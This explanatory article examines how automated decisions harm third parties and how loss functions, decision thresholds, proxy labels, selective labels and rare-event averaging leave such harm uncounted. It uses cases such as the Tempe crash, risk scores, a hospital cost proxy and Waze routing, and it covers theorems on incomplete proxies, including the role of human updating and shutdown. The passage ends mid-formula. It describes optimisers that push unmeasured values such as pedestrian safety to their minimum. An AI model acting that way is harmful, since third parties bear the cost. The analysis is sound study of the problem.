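# Harm to third parties from automated decisions, and why loss functions can miss it

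## Who the third parties are and what a loss function measures

Automated systems can affect people who are not their customers. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (Fortune, 2019). In Florida in 2014, police arrested 18-year-old Brisha Borden for taking a child's bicycle and scooter, and a commercial program rated her at high risk of committing more crimes. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that she had no new charges two years later.

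Companies and public agencies now use software to decide, or help decide, when a car brakes, whom police question and whose benefits stop. Much of this software learns from past cases. Training adjusts it to make the average loss, a single number that measures how wrong its outputs are, as small as possible. The people who choose the formula for that number don't have to account for what a wrong output does to a pedestrian or a defendant, and often they don't. Determining whether that omission explains the harm in a particular case is harder than it looks.

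### Who counts as a third party

A third party is someone affected by a system's decision who does not run the system and does not buy or choose its service. The deployer is the company or public agency that uses the system and acts on its output. Passengers in a robotaxi are customers, and so is a driver who buys a car with driver assistance. A pedestrian in front of either car is a third party, and so are the people in other cars.

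Third parties are harder to identify in courts and welfare offices, because the people affected by a decision also deal with the organisation. A benefit claimant applies for the money, and a defendant may answer some of the questions that go into the risk score. But neither chose the software, and neither can go to another office that doesn't use it. Both are therefore third parties, and the agency is the deployer. A loan applicant is in much the same position, as a customer of the bank but not of the scoring model it uses.

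Third parties are easiest to overlook when no system assessed them. Suppose a man gets a low risk score, a judge releases him, and he assaults a stranger. The stranger is also a third party, although the software that scored him had no data about her.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) instead groups users and bystanders together as "AI subjects", meaning any person, group or organisation that the use of a system affects. It also follows the EU's AI Act in separating the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. One company can be both, as Uber was with its test cars. In Borden's case, a firm named Northpointe supplied the program and the authorities in Broward County used it.

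Third parties make up a large share of the people whom AI systems are known to have hurt. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviewed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. Members of the public were harmed in 39% of them and users in 35%, with some incidents counted under both. "Public" here means people harmed during ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or applying to a government office. Job applicants are in a separate category, so "public" only loosely matches "third party". *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported generative AI incidents harmed people or groups who were not interacting with the system.

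These figures show that harm to outsiders is common among the cases that get noticed, but probably nothing more. They don't give a rate of harm because, as Richards and colleagues point out, the database depends on what journalists find surprising and on what a handful of volunteers submit, almost all of it in English.

### How training works

Suppose a county wants to predict which defendants police will arrest again within two years. Its supplier collects records of past defendants. Each record, called an example, holds facts about the person, such as age and earlier convictions, and a label, which records the outcome as 1 if police arrested the person again and 0 if they did not. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns the facts into a prediction, a probability between 0 and 1. The adjustable numbers are arbitrary at the start, so the first predictions are useless.

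A loss function puts a figure on how wrong each prediction is. In their textbook, Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, define it as a function that takes two inputs, the prediction and the true value, and returns one number. Training computes that number for the examples, shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in whatever direction lowers the average, and repeats. Statisticians call the principle empirical risk minimisation. In the notation of Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, it means searching for the model $h$ that makes this quantity smallest:

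$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i),\, y_i)$$

There are $m$ examples. For the $i$-th person, $x_i$ is the recorded facts, $y_i$ is the label and $h(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. $L$ is the loss function. The average is "empirical" because it is taken over the examples the developer has. The developer would prefer to minimise the average loss over everyone the model will be used on, which statisticians call the "risk", but nobody has those data. If the examples come from the same population, the two averages converge as $m$ grows.

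For yes-or-no outcomes a standard choice is log loss, which Google's *Logistic regression*, a lesson for developers, sets out as an average over all examples. For a single person with label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ it comes to

$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. For a woman whom police never arrest again, $y = 0$. If the model gave her a probability of 0.2, the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22 with natural logarithms. A predicted probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 1.61, and 0.99 gives 4.61. The loss is much larger when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome, which pushes the predictions towards probabilities that match how often the event happens.

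Suppose the model gave a 0.2 probability of rearrest to a man whom police do arrest again. His loss is also 1.61. The loss is the same whether the error might jail a harmless woman or free a dangerous man, and it would be the same if a spam filter had misjudged an email by that much. Varshney criticizes loss functions in general for measuring an abstract gap between predicted and true values, whereas safety is about things like loss of life.

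Accurate prediction is often what the third party needs. A more accurate score would have helped Borden, and a car that recognises pedestrians more reliably is safer for them even if its training included no penalty for deaths. So when a loss function has no term for a harm, that alone is not evidence that the omission caused the harm.

Training often optimises more than the loss, because developers add penalties, such as one that discourages needlessly complicated models. The training objective is the loss (or, in systems that learn by trial and error, a reward) averaged over the data, together with any such penalties. A developer who wants to count a harm can therefore add a penalty for it without changing the loss function.

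### From a score to an action

Predicting a probability and deciding how to act on it are separate steps. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the manual of the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares them to asking how likely rain is and asking whether to take an umbrella. The decision threshold, which links the two steps, is the score above which the deployer acts, for example by braking, investigating or detaining. In scikit-learn, the threshold is a probability of 0.5 unless somebody changes it.

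A decision based on a threshold can go wrong in two ways. A false flag (false positive) marks someone as a risk, suspect or fraudster when they are not one. A miss (false negative) leaves a real danger or offender unmarked.

| | The danger or offence is real | There is no danger or offence |
|---|---|---|
| **The system flags it** | Correct flag | False flag: a harmless defendant gets a high-risk label; a car brakes hard for a plastic bag |
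| **The system does not flag it** | Miss: a released defendant attacks someone; a car does not brake for a pedestrian | Correct clearance |

Who is harmed by an error depends on the application. In criminal justice, a false flag harms the person wrongly flagged, and a miss harms a stranger. On the road, a false flag mostly endangers the car's passengers and the driver behind, while a miss can kill a pedestrian. A deployer that cares only about its customers' comfort therefore has a reason to tolerate misses in a car that it would not have in a burglar alarm, where a miss harms the customer.

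Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. As Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains with a spam filter, a higher threshold means fewer legitimate emails in the spam folder and more spam in the inbox. The sensible place to put it depends on what each error costs. Let a false flag cost $F$ and a miss cost $M$, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a person with probability $p$ of being a real danger, flagging costs $(1-p)F$ on average and not flagging costs $pM$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

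$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

This is a special case of a rule that Hardt and Recht prove for any set of losses. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold drops to 0.02. A scikit-learn example ends up with about the same threshold after tuning it to "a utility metric defined by the business", in that case an insurance company. The tuning changes the decisions but not the underlying model, which gives every case the same probability as before.

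$F$ and $M$ always represent harm to somebody. A county that counts its own embarrassment when a released defendant offends, but not the nights a harmless defendant spends in jail, has in effect set $F$ close to zero. The policy that minimizes the harm it counts is then to flag nearly everyone. Retraining the model on log loss would not fix this, because its probabilities could already be accurate.

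In Hardt and Recht's theory, the loss function includes these costs, so one formula could in principle be used both to train the model and to set the decision threshold. Developers can also train on a generic loss, such as log loss, and choose the threshold afterwards. There are then two sets of costs, possibly chosen by different people, so blaming "the loss function" is ambiguous.

### What the deployer wants

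The threshold reflects the deployer's own aim, such as profit, fewer crimes or lower fraud losses. A lender may want profit but train its model on log loss, which doesn't measure money. Varshney uses lending to show how much it matters whose aim is considered. The applicant wants a loan regardless of ability to repay, the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants the system not to discriminate against protected groups. Of these three aims, the usual loss function fits only the lender's.

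Harm can arise at this level even when the prediction is perfect. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer that knows exactly how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a certain number. The prediction error is zero, but the rule still disadvantages anyone likely to take the parental leave that the company itself offers. A better loss function for predicting hours could not help these applicants, because the harm comes from the decision to hire by hours.

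Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must file risk reports, which give some evidence of what companies pay attention to. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to these filings. In half the cases, the company had disclosed no risk of that type, either before the incident or in its next regular report. Companies that had only deployed the system had mentioned the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the filings exist to inform investors. Harm to outsiders belongs in them only once it threatens the company's finances, and a firm could take a risk seriously in its engineering without telling shareholders.

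### Costs that land on outsiders

Economists call this problem an externality, which is a cost of an activity that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it and are not compensated for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a car with faulty brakes. The fault endangers the people inside, who can refuse to buy the car or pay less for it if they know. It also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who have no such influence because they are not buying the car. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to this second group, because they do not bear the full cost to society. They add that this assumes firms care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case and not a realistic description.

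An externality and a gap in a loss function can each occur without the other. A company that will never pay for a pedestrian's injury might still penalise near-collisions heavily in training, because its engineers care about safety or a regulator requires it. Another company that expects to pay in full for such injuries might leave near-collisions out of the loss, because it handles the danger with a cautious threshold or a human supervisor.

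The standard remedies for externalities are liability after the harm and regulation before it, and both need someone to hold responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* argues that when several components and permissions jointly lead a software agent to place a harmful order, no liability rule can work without a record of what each contributed. Risk scores present a simpler version of the same problem, since a firm may train the model, an agency may set the threshold, and a judge may make the decision.

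Harm to a third party can go uncounted in the training loss, the decision threshold, or the deployer's aim. One way to tell which is to ask what change would have prevented the harm. If the same model with a different threshold would have spared the person, the training loss was probably not at fault. If even a perfect predictor would have led to the same injury, the aim was wrong. The loss function is the most likely cause when including the harm in the training objective would have made the predictions better for the victim. Some cases will fit none of these, because engineers wrote the decisive rule by hand or a human check failed. The Tempe crash may be one of them, since, according to Fortune, Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

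## How a loss function can leave out harm to other people

A loss function can miss harm to third parties in at least five ways. It may have no input that reflects the harm. It may weight errors only by how much they hurt the deployer. The label may record something other than what matters to the person affected. The decision may prevent anyone from seeing the outcomes that would have shown it to be wrong. Or the harm may be in the data but too rare to change the average loss much. These problems need different fixes, and the usual defence of loss functions works for only one of them.

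### No term for the harm

A standard loss depends only on the prediction and the label, not on how much an error hurts the person affected. If a model gives two loan applicants the same low chance of repaying, and both would have repaid, the loss is the same for both, even if one wanted the money for a second car and the other wanted it to avoid eviction. Varshney points out that counting harm to people may require a third input, the facts about the person, so that $L(h(x), y)$ becomes $L(x, h(x), y)$. An error could then count for more when it does serious damage.

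This is also why the usual loss fits the lender's aims but not the applicant's or society's. Society's interest in equal treatment concerns a pattern across many decisions, and adding up each person's separate loss doesn't capture it. To address this, Varshney suggests adding a constraint that limits the ratio between the average harm in two groups.

None of this helps people who have no record in the data. Leonia, New Jersey, is near one of the bridges into New York City. As the navigation app Waze grew popular, it sent more drivers through Leonia whenever the highway was busy, and the town's streets filled up at rush hour. Leonia briefly closed its roads to outside traffic, which turned out to be illegal. An app that looks for its users' fastest route has no term in its loss function for the people who live along that route. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the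 assumptions behind fairness solutions*, add that Waze had no explicit way to get feedback from non-users affected by its routes. Some residents reported road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put this kind of omission into symbols. (The title is short for "protective optimization technologies", tools that outsiders can use to push back against such systems.) Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable settings of a system. The provider's utility $U(\theta)$ is the value that the provider gets out of it. The social utility $B(\theta)$ is the benefit to everyone the system affects. The provider doesn't know $B$, only its own version of it, $\hat{B}$. So even a provider with the best intentions can only solve

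$$\max_{\theta}\,\{U(\theta),\ \hat{B}(\theta)\}$$

The two goals may conflict. Kulynych and colleagues therefore keep only the settings at which neither goal can improve without hurting the other, and assume that the provider generously picks the one with the highest $\hat{B}$. Call that choice $\theta^*$, and let $\theta^\circ$ be the choice the same provider would have made if it had known the true $B$. The externality is the difference in true social utility:

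$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ)$$

In this example with invented numbers, the app earns money in proportion to the minutes it saves its users, and it counts only benefits to users as social benefit.

| Routing | Minutes saved by users | Minutes lost by residents | Provider's version, $\hat{B}$ | True benefit, $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some cars through the town | 600 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
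| As many cars as possible through the town | 700 | 900 | 700 | −200 |

The provider picks the last row, which is best on both measures it can see. If it had known $B$, it would have picked the middle row, so $\Delta B$ is −200 − 400, or −600 minutes. Its users would have given up only 100 minutes.

The provider in this example means well, and the whole loss comes from not counting residents. Kulynych and colleagues expect the gap to be larger when a provider has no reason to care about $B$, or gains by shifting harm onto others. Even a provider with full knowledge can cause harm, because the purpose of the system may itself be harmful. For example, a facial recognition system for surveillance may work equally well for every skin colour, but it still reduces the whole population's privacy.

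In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) writes the effect of a policy on social welfare as $\sum_i \omega_i\, dV_i$, where $dV_i$ is the change in person $i$'s welfare and $\omega_i$ is the weight that person gets. Economists can work backwards from any chosen policy to a set of weights that would justify it. When the company moves from the middle row to the last, users gain 100 minutes and residents lose 700, so the move is justified only if a resident's minute is worth less than a seventh of a user's, even though nobody at the company need have held that view. Leaving residents out of the loss function sets their weight to zero.

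### A price that counts only the deployer's losses

A deployer can assign costs to errors and still get those costs wrong. Suppose a welfare agency has a model that gives each claimant a probability $p$ of fraud. Checking a claimant costs the agency 50, and undetected fraud costs it 1,000. A false flag wastes 50. Missing a fraud costs 950 more than catching it, because catching it also requires a check.

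The earlier rule still applies, so a claimant is flagged when $p$ is above the threshold $t = F/(F+M)$. A correct flag also has a cost here, so $F$ and $M$ are the extra costs of a false flag and a miss compared with the right decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version, with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes, and shows that the decision still depends on a single threshold.

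For the agency, $t$ = 50/(50 + 950), or 5%. This leaves out the harm to a person it wrongly accuses. Their payments stop, their rent goes unpaid, and they may spend months trying to prove their innocence. If that harm comes to 2,000, including it raises $F$ to 2,050 and the threshold to 2,050/3,000, or about 68%.

The agency flags claimants with a probability of fraud between 5% and 68% only under the first rule. At the bottom of that range, 19 out of 20 are innocent, and even at the top nearly a third are. Of 100 claimants at 20%, for example, 80 are innocent. Flagging all 100 wastes 4,000 on checking innocent people and avoids 19,000 in losses from missed fraud, so the agency gains 15,000, while the 80 innocent people lose 160,000 between them.

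The model is the same under both rules, with the same probabilities and the same log loss. But the second rule lets the 20 fraudulent claims through, and taxpayers pay for them. The threshold also depends heavily on the figure of 2,000, which a real agency would have to estimate. If the figure were 100, the threshold would be about 14%, and at 900 it would be 50%. Counting harm to outsiders can also make a system less lenient. In a car, the pedestrian's injury belongs in $M$, so including it lowers the threshold and makes the car brake more readily.

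Textbook examples tend to measure errors by their effect on the deployer. Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from one baseline, the decision-maker's position before the decision, and uses this to correct the cost table that came with a set of German credit data. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Elkan objects that the bank's cash flow is the same either way, so the two entries must be equal. This is correct accounting for the bank, but a refused applicant who could have repaid loses something that one who could not have repaid does not, and no entry in the corrected table reflects that loss.

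In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys a customer. The equivalent entry is 10 in Probabl's fraud detection tutorial, *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, where the other entries are the firm's commission and its fraud losses. In both, the cardholder's trouble counts only to the extent that it costs the firm money. A benefits agency may lose nothing by annoying a claimant, who can't go elsewhere the way a cardholder can switch banks.

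### A label that stands in for something else

The loss measures how far a prediction is from its label, so what the model learns to predict depends on what the label records. Developers often can't measure what they want to predict, so they use a proxy label, which is a measurable substitute, such as arrests for crime. The model can then predict arrests very accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

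In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assessed about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

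Sicker people generally need more care, but some people get less than they need, so the cost of their care can understate how sick they are. Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. All of the patients had insurance, so lack of cover was not the reason. The researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.

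Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

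The program predicted cost adequately. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were also close at higher scores. The developers had also left race out of the inputs. A more accurate model of the same label would have reproduced the gap in health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is reliable and well measured.

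To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at predicting costs. Its top 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but their review did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of risk scores.

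It's less clear that anyone made a mistake. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, points out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs regardless of who benefited. In that case, cost was the right label for a bad goal. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of cost reasonable, given that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. The manufacturer's response suggests that, for the manufacturer at least, the label was a mistake. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. A company that cared only about predicting spending would have had little reason to do that, except perhaps to protect its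 reputation.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Even a good label can be missing for some people. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant can't commit the offense that the risk score predicted, so nobody finds out whether they would have. Researchers call labels whose availability depends on the decision selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where the records show whether a defendant missed a court date only if the judge released them. Similarly, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that a lender learns about repayment only from loans it made, and an employer sees job performance only for people it hired.

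Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 defendants and the judge detains all 200. Police later rearrest 80 of the 800 who went free. Those 80 are misses, and all are on record. The number of false flags could be anything from 0 to 200, because the detained defendants had no chance to be rearrested. If everyone had gone free, anywhere from 8% to 28% could have been rearrested, and the county's records would be the same across that whole range.

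If the county trains its next model on the 800 released defendants, a wrongly detained person adds nothing to the loss. Entering the detained as "not rearrested" would teach the model that people whom judges consider dangerous are safe. With the detained left out, the county sees the errors that hurt strangers but not those that hurt defendants. If it corrects only the errors it sees, it will probably detain more people over time.

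Different decisions leave different errors unrecorded. An honest fraud investigation reveals whether the people flagged committed fraud but leaves the outcome unknown for everyone else, so fraud that was never flagged goes unrecorded.

Statisticians can fill some of the gap by comparing detained defendants with released ones who have similar records. But judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that researchers can't tell from the data alone whether such hidden information affected the decisions, so they need outside knowledge of how the decisions were made.

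*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how well anyone can measure the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness under these conditions. When the decision-maker may know more than the algorithm, the paper can only narrow the answer to a range. A single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, detention was unrelated to what they would have done if released, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The first assumption is hard to believe because an attentive judge may act on relevant facts that weren't recorded.

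Methods for evaluating such systems are improving. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a method for estimating how a system performs when the only data come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed the method and demonstrated it in a real criminal justice setting. But such estimates concern a whole population and can't show which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

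### Rare harms in a large average

Training minimises the average loss, so a serious error in one case can have almost no effect if there are enough other cases. Suppose a model is trained on 10 million frames of video, which is about 93 hours of driving at 30 frames a second. One frame shows a pedestrian, and the model assigns a probability of only 0.001 to a pedestrian being there. The log loss for that frame is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9, which is a heavy penalty for a single example, but it adds only about 0.0000007 to the mean over all the frames.

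Suppose a change to the model lowers the loss by 0.0001 on each ordinary frame, perhaps by slightly raising the probability it assigns to an empty road being empty. The mean loss falls by 0.0001, about 145 times as much as the missed pedestrian added. If the model can't both make this gain and detect the pedestrian, training will favour the gain. More realistically, a pedestrian might stay in view for two seconds, or 60 frames, but missing all 60 still adds only about 0.00004.

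A model with enough capacity may do both, so the conflict doesn't always arise. It did arise with C4.5, a program for learning decision trees. Elkan describes how, when the other classes were rare, C4.5 often cut the whole tree down to a single rule that put every case in the common class. Such a rule is almost always right but never finds the rare cases. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. If a group makes up 1% of the data and a model is wrong about half of its members and right about everyone else, its accuracy is 99.5%. Overdorf and colleagues list high accuracy combined with errors that fall on minorities among the common externalities of such systems.

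Developers can give the rare frames more weight, and a weight of about 145 would make the single pedestrian count as much as the small gain on all the other frames. But weighting can only help if the training data include such frames, and Varshney warns that some situations are too rare to appear there at all. In those situations, no data constrain the model's output, so it depends on the assumptions built into the model's design. Varshney also questions whether the average error is the right goal for some uses. If a hospital will use a model on only a handful of patients, the largest error matters more than the average.

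### How much moving the threshold can repair

A practitioner might answer that much of this criticism blames the wrong part of the system, because a loss function is only a tool for getting accurate probabilities, and values belong in the threshold, where people can see and debate them. Elkan similarly advises training on the data as they are, then working out the best decision from the probabilities and the costs. One reason is that changing the mix of examples in the training data has little effect on the standard learning methods that Elkan examined. The approach is also convenient, because if a court doubles the compensation for false accusations, the agency can change $F$ the same day without retraining the model.

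This method fully solves the problem when the mistake is a wrong weight on one kind of error. The welfare agency gets from 5% to 68% by changing one number, and the log loss it trained on was fine. But the method needs sound probabilities. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* allows developers to set the threshold directly from the costs if the data are representative and plentiful and the model is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people it scores at 20% are real cases. Proxy labels, selective labels and rare harms can each break those conditions, or make the method unhelpful even when the conditions hold.

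The health program's predictions of cost were well calibrated. A lower cut-off would have let in more patients of both races, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so no single cut-off would have picked out the neediest. In the bail example, nobody can check whether predictions are calibrated for kinds of defendants whom judges never release. A county could assign a large loss to a night in jail and still detain the wrong people if the probabilities it compares with the threshold are too high.

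To brake for the pedestrian, the car would need a threshold below 0.001, and it would then also brake for every shadow with the same score. A lower threshold helps only if the model already scores pedestrians higher than shadows, which depends on its training.

Changing the threshold can sometimes make up for a term missing from the loss function. When the harm falls on the person scored, and the agency knows roughly how large it is, the threshold can vary from person to person, with a higher $F$ for a claimant who has children to feed. This would do much of what Varshney wants a third input to do. It would not help the residents of Leonia, because a route planner predicts travel times, and no threshold on a travel time measures how the traffic affects them. Either the planner's objective has to include their losses, or a rule has to keep cars off certain streets.

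The reply also overlooks the value judgments made in choosing the label, before anyone sets a threshold. Choosing cost over illness as the label changed who got help. Someone also still has to set the right penalties. Overdorf and colleagues object to treating every bad objective as a design accident, because a provider may have chosen it on purpose. An agency that sets $F$ at 50 may know about the other 2,000.

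## Mathematical results on objectives that omit a harm

The examples so far used invented numbers, and with other numbers the omissions might have done little damage. Two groups of researchers have proved theorems that give more general conditions for when omissions do damage. One group studied objectives that leave out something people value, and the other studied harm that doesn't show up in records of outcomes. Their conclusions are certain wherever their assumptions hold, but checking those assumptions for a particular delivery fleet or court requires data.

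### Objectives that name only some of what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world with $L$ numbers, called attributes. People value every attribute, so utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. The attributes compete for resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value, $b_i$.

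A machine then receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy to the highest value the constraint allows. These are the model's only assumptions about how the machine works.

Take a delivery company whose vans have a speed $v$ and a level of pedestrian safety $w$, with $v + w \le 6$. Once the company reaches that limit, each extra step of speed costs a step of safety, perhaps because the vans brake later. Let utility be

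$$U(v,w) = -64\,(2^{-v} + 2^{-w})$$

Each one-step increase in speed then halves the loss from slow deliveries, and each one-step decrease in safety doubles the loss from injuries. The zero point of both scales is arbitrary, so a negative safety value just means more danger than at zero. The company's software maximises $v$ alone.

| Speed | Safety | Cost of slow deliveries | Cost of injuries | Total cost |
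|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| 9 | −3 | 0.1 | 512 | 512 |
| 12 | −6 | 0.02 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The first three steps are a large improvement. After that, the injuries each step causes outweigh the time it saves, but the software keeps going because injuries don't affect its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose the process settled with the vans' safety above its minimum. Giving up a little safety would free resources for a little more speed, which would raise the proxy, so the process can't have settled there. This argument holds however much people value safety.

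The damage therefore depends on the lower limit on $w$. If speed limiters keep $w$ from falling below 3, the software stops at the best possible point, and omitting the harm from the objective does no damage. With a limit of 0, people end up as badly off as they started, and with a limit of −6 the cost is 4,096.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact (here, closed and bounded), so no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while utility stays at or above $u$. The vans meet this condition. For example, the total cost stays at 100 or less only if speed and safety each lie between about −0.6 and 6.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every $u$, a low enough floor on an unnamed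 attribute guarantees that utility ends at $u$ or below.

The condition fails if utility is $v + w$, because a step of speed is then always worth exactly a step of safety, and people lose nothing however much safety the software trades for speed. The guarantee typically comes from diminishing returns, where each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

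Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give an example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

### What the two remedies require

One remedy is to limit the machine's impact by holding every unnamed attribute at its starting value. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But a van fleet that starts in the first row of the table couldn't speed up, so it would miss the improvement from 65 to 16. The machine would also have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard to do robustly. Researchers have tried approximations that penalise side effects.

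The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. The proxy should be whatever would benefit people most per unit of resources. For the vans, that is speed at first, but at $v = 3$ speed and safety bring the same benefit per unit, so the company should switch the machine off.

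This depends on three demanding conditions. The person has to see the attributes that the proxy leaves out and know what they are worth. The machine has to change the world slowly compared with how often the person checks it, since a company that first checks after nine steps will find a cost of 512. The machine must also not waste resources. Otherwise, it could destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in speed, and the only policy with a guaranteed result would be to switch it off immediately.

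Third parties pose a further difficulty because the model has a single "principal", such as a user, designer or company, who has the utility function $U$ and does the updating. If the principal doesn't care about pedestrians, their safety isn't in $U$. The theorems still hold if $U$ is read as everyone's welfare, but updating then depends on a company correcting a harm that it doesn't bear and may not see, as with Waze and the residents of Leonia, or on a regulator forcing it to.

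### Limited damage and badly weighted objectives

Actual fleets can't do unlimited damage, so the second theorem matters less in practice than the first. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to worlds where the possible values are bounded. It also addresses Neth's (2026) objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit an attribute entirely. Its proxies include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates.

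Their result concerns the frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Some proxy of this kind will push human value to $\eta$ or lower exactly when some point on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less. Suppose the delivery company counts injuries correctly but overstates the cost of slowness by a factor of 64. Its software will choose $v = 6$ and $w = 0$, and the true cost will be 65 again. So adding a term for the harm doesn't help much if its relative weight is far too low, which was also the welfare agency's mistake. A fourfold overstatement, though, would raise the true cost only from 16 to 20. The theorem proves that a bad enough weighting exists, but in this example the weights must be far off to do much damage.

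Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with people almost everywhere and still be disastrous. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and so four settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An objective could match human values on the other three settings yet give the collision the highest score. They stress that they have proved only that such objectives exist. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce.

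*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves the stronger result that very capable agents cause catastrophe when they maximise a proxy, unless its designers have specified it in astronomical detail. But it also proves that a much simpler proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, as in the first three steps of the van example.

It takes crash data to find out whether a real fleet is in the first row of the table, the fourth, or not in the table at all. It may not be in the table because a company that hasn't reached the limit of its resources can become faster and safer at once, for example by detecting pedestrians better.

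### Harm that the outcomes don't reveal

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that an objective that counts deaths can still miss a harm. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug, labelled "mild" in the table, cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest.

 The other, "risky" drug cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. If allergies are unrelated to who would have survived untreated, 100 patients on each drug fare as follows:

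| | Mild drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Would have survived untreated, and survive | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have survived untreated, and die | 0 | 10 |
| **Total survivors** | **80** | **80** |

Both drugs have the same survival rate, but only the risky one kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened under a default action $\bar a$, here no treatment. Leaving out background facts about the patient, the expected harm of an action $a$ is

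$$E[h \mid a] = E\left[\max(0,\ U_{\bar a} - U_a)\right]$$

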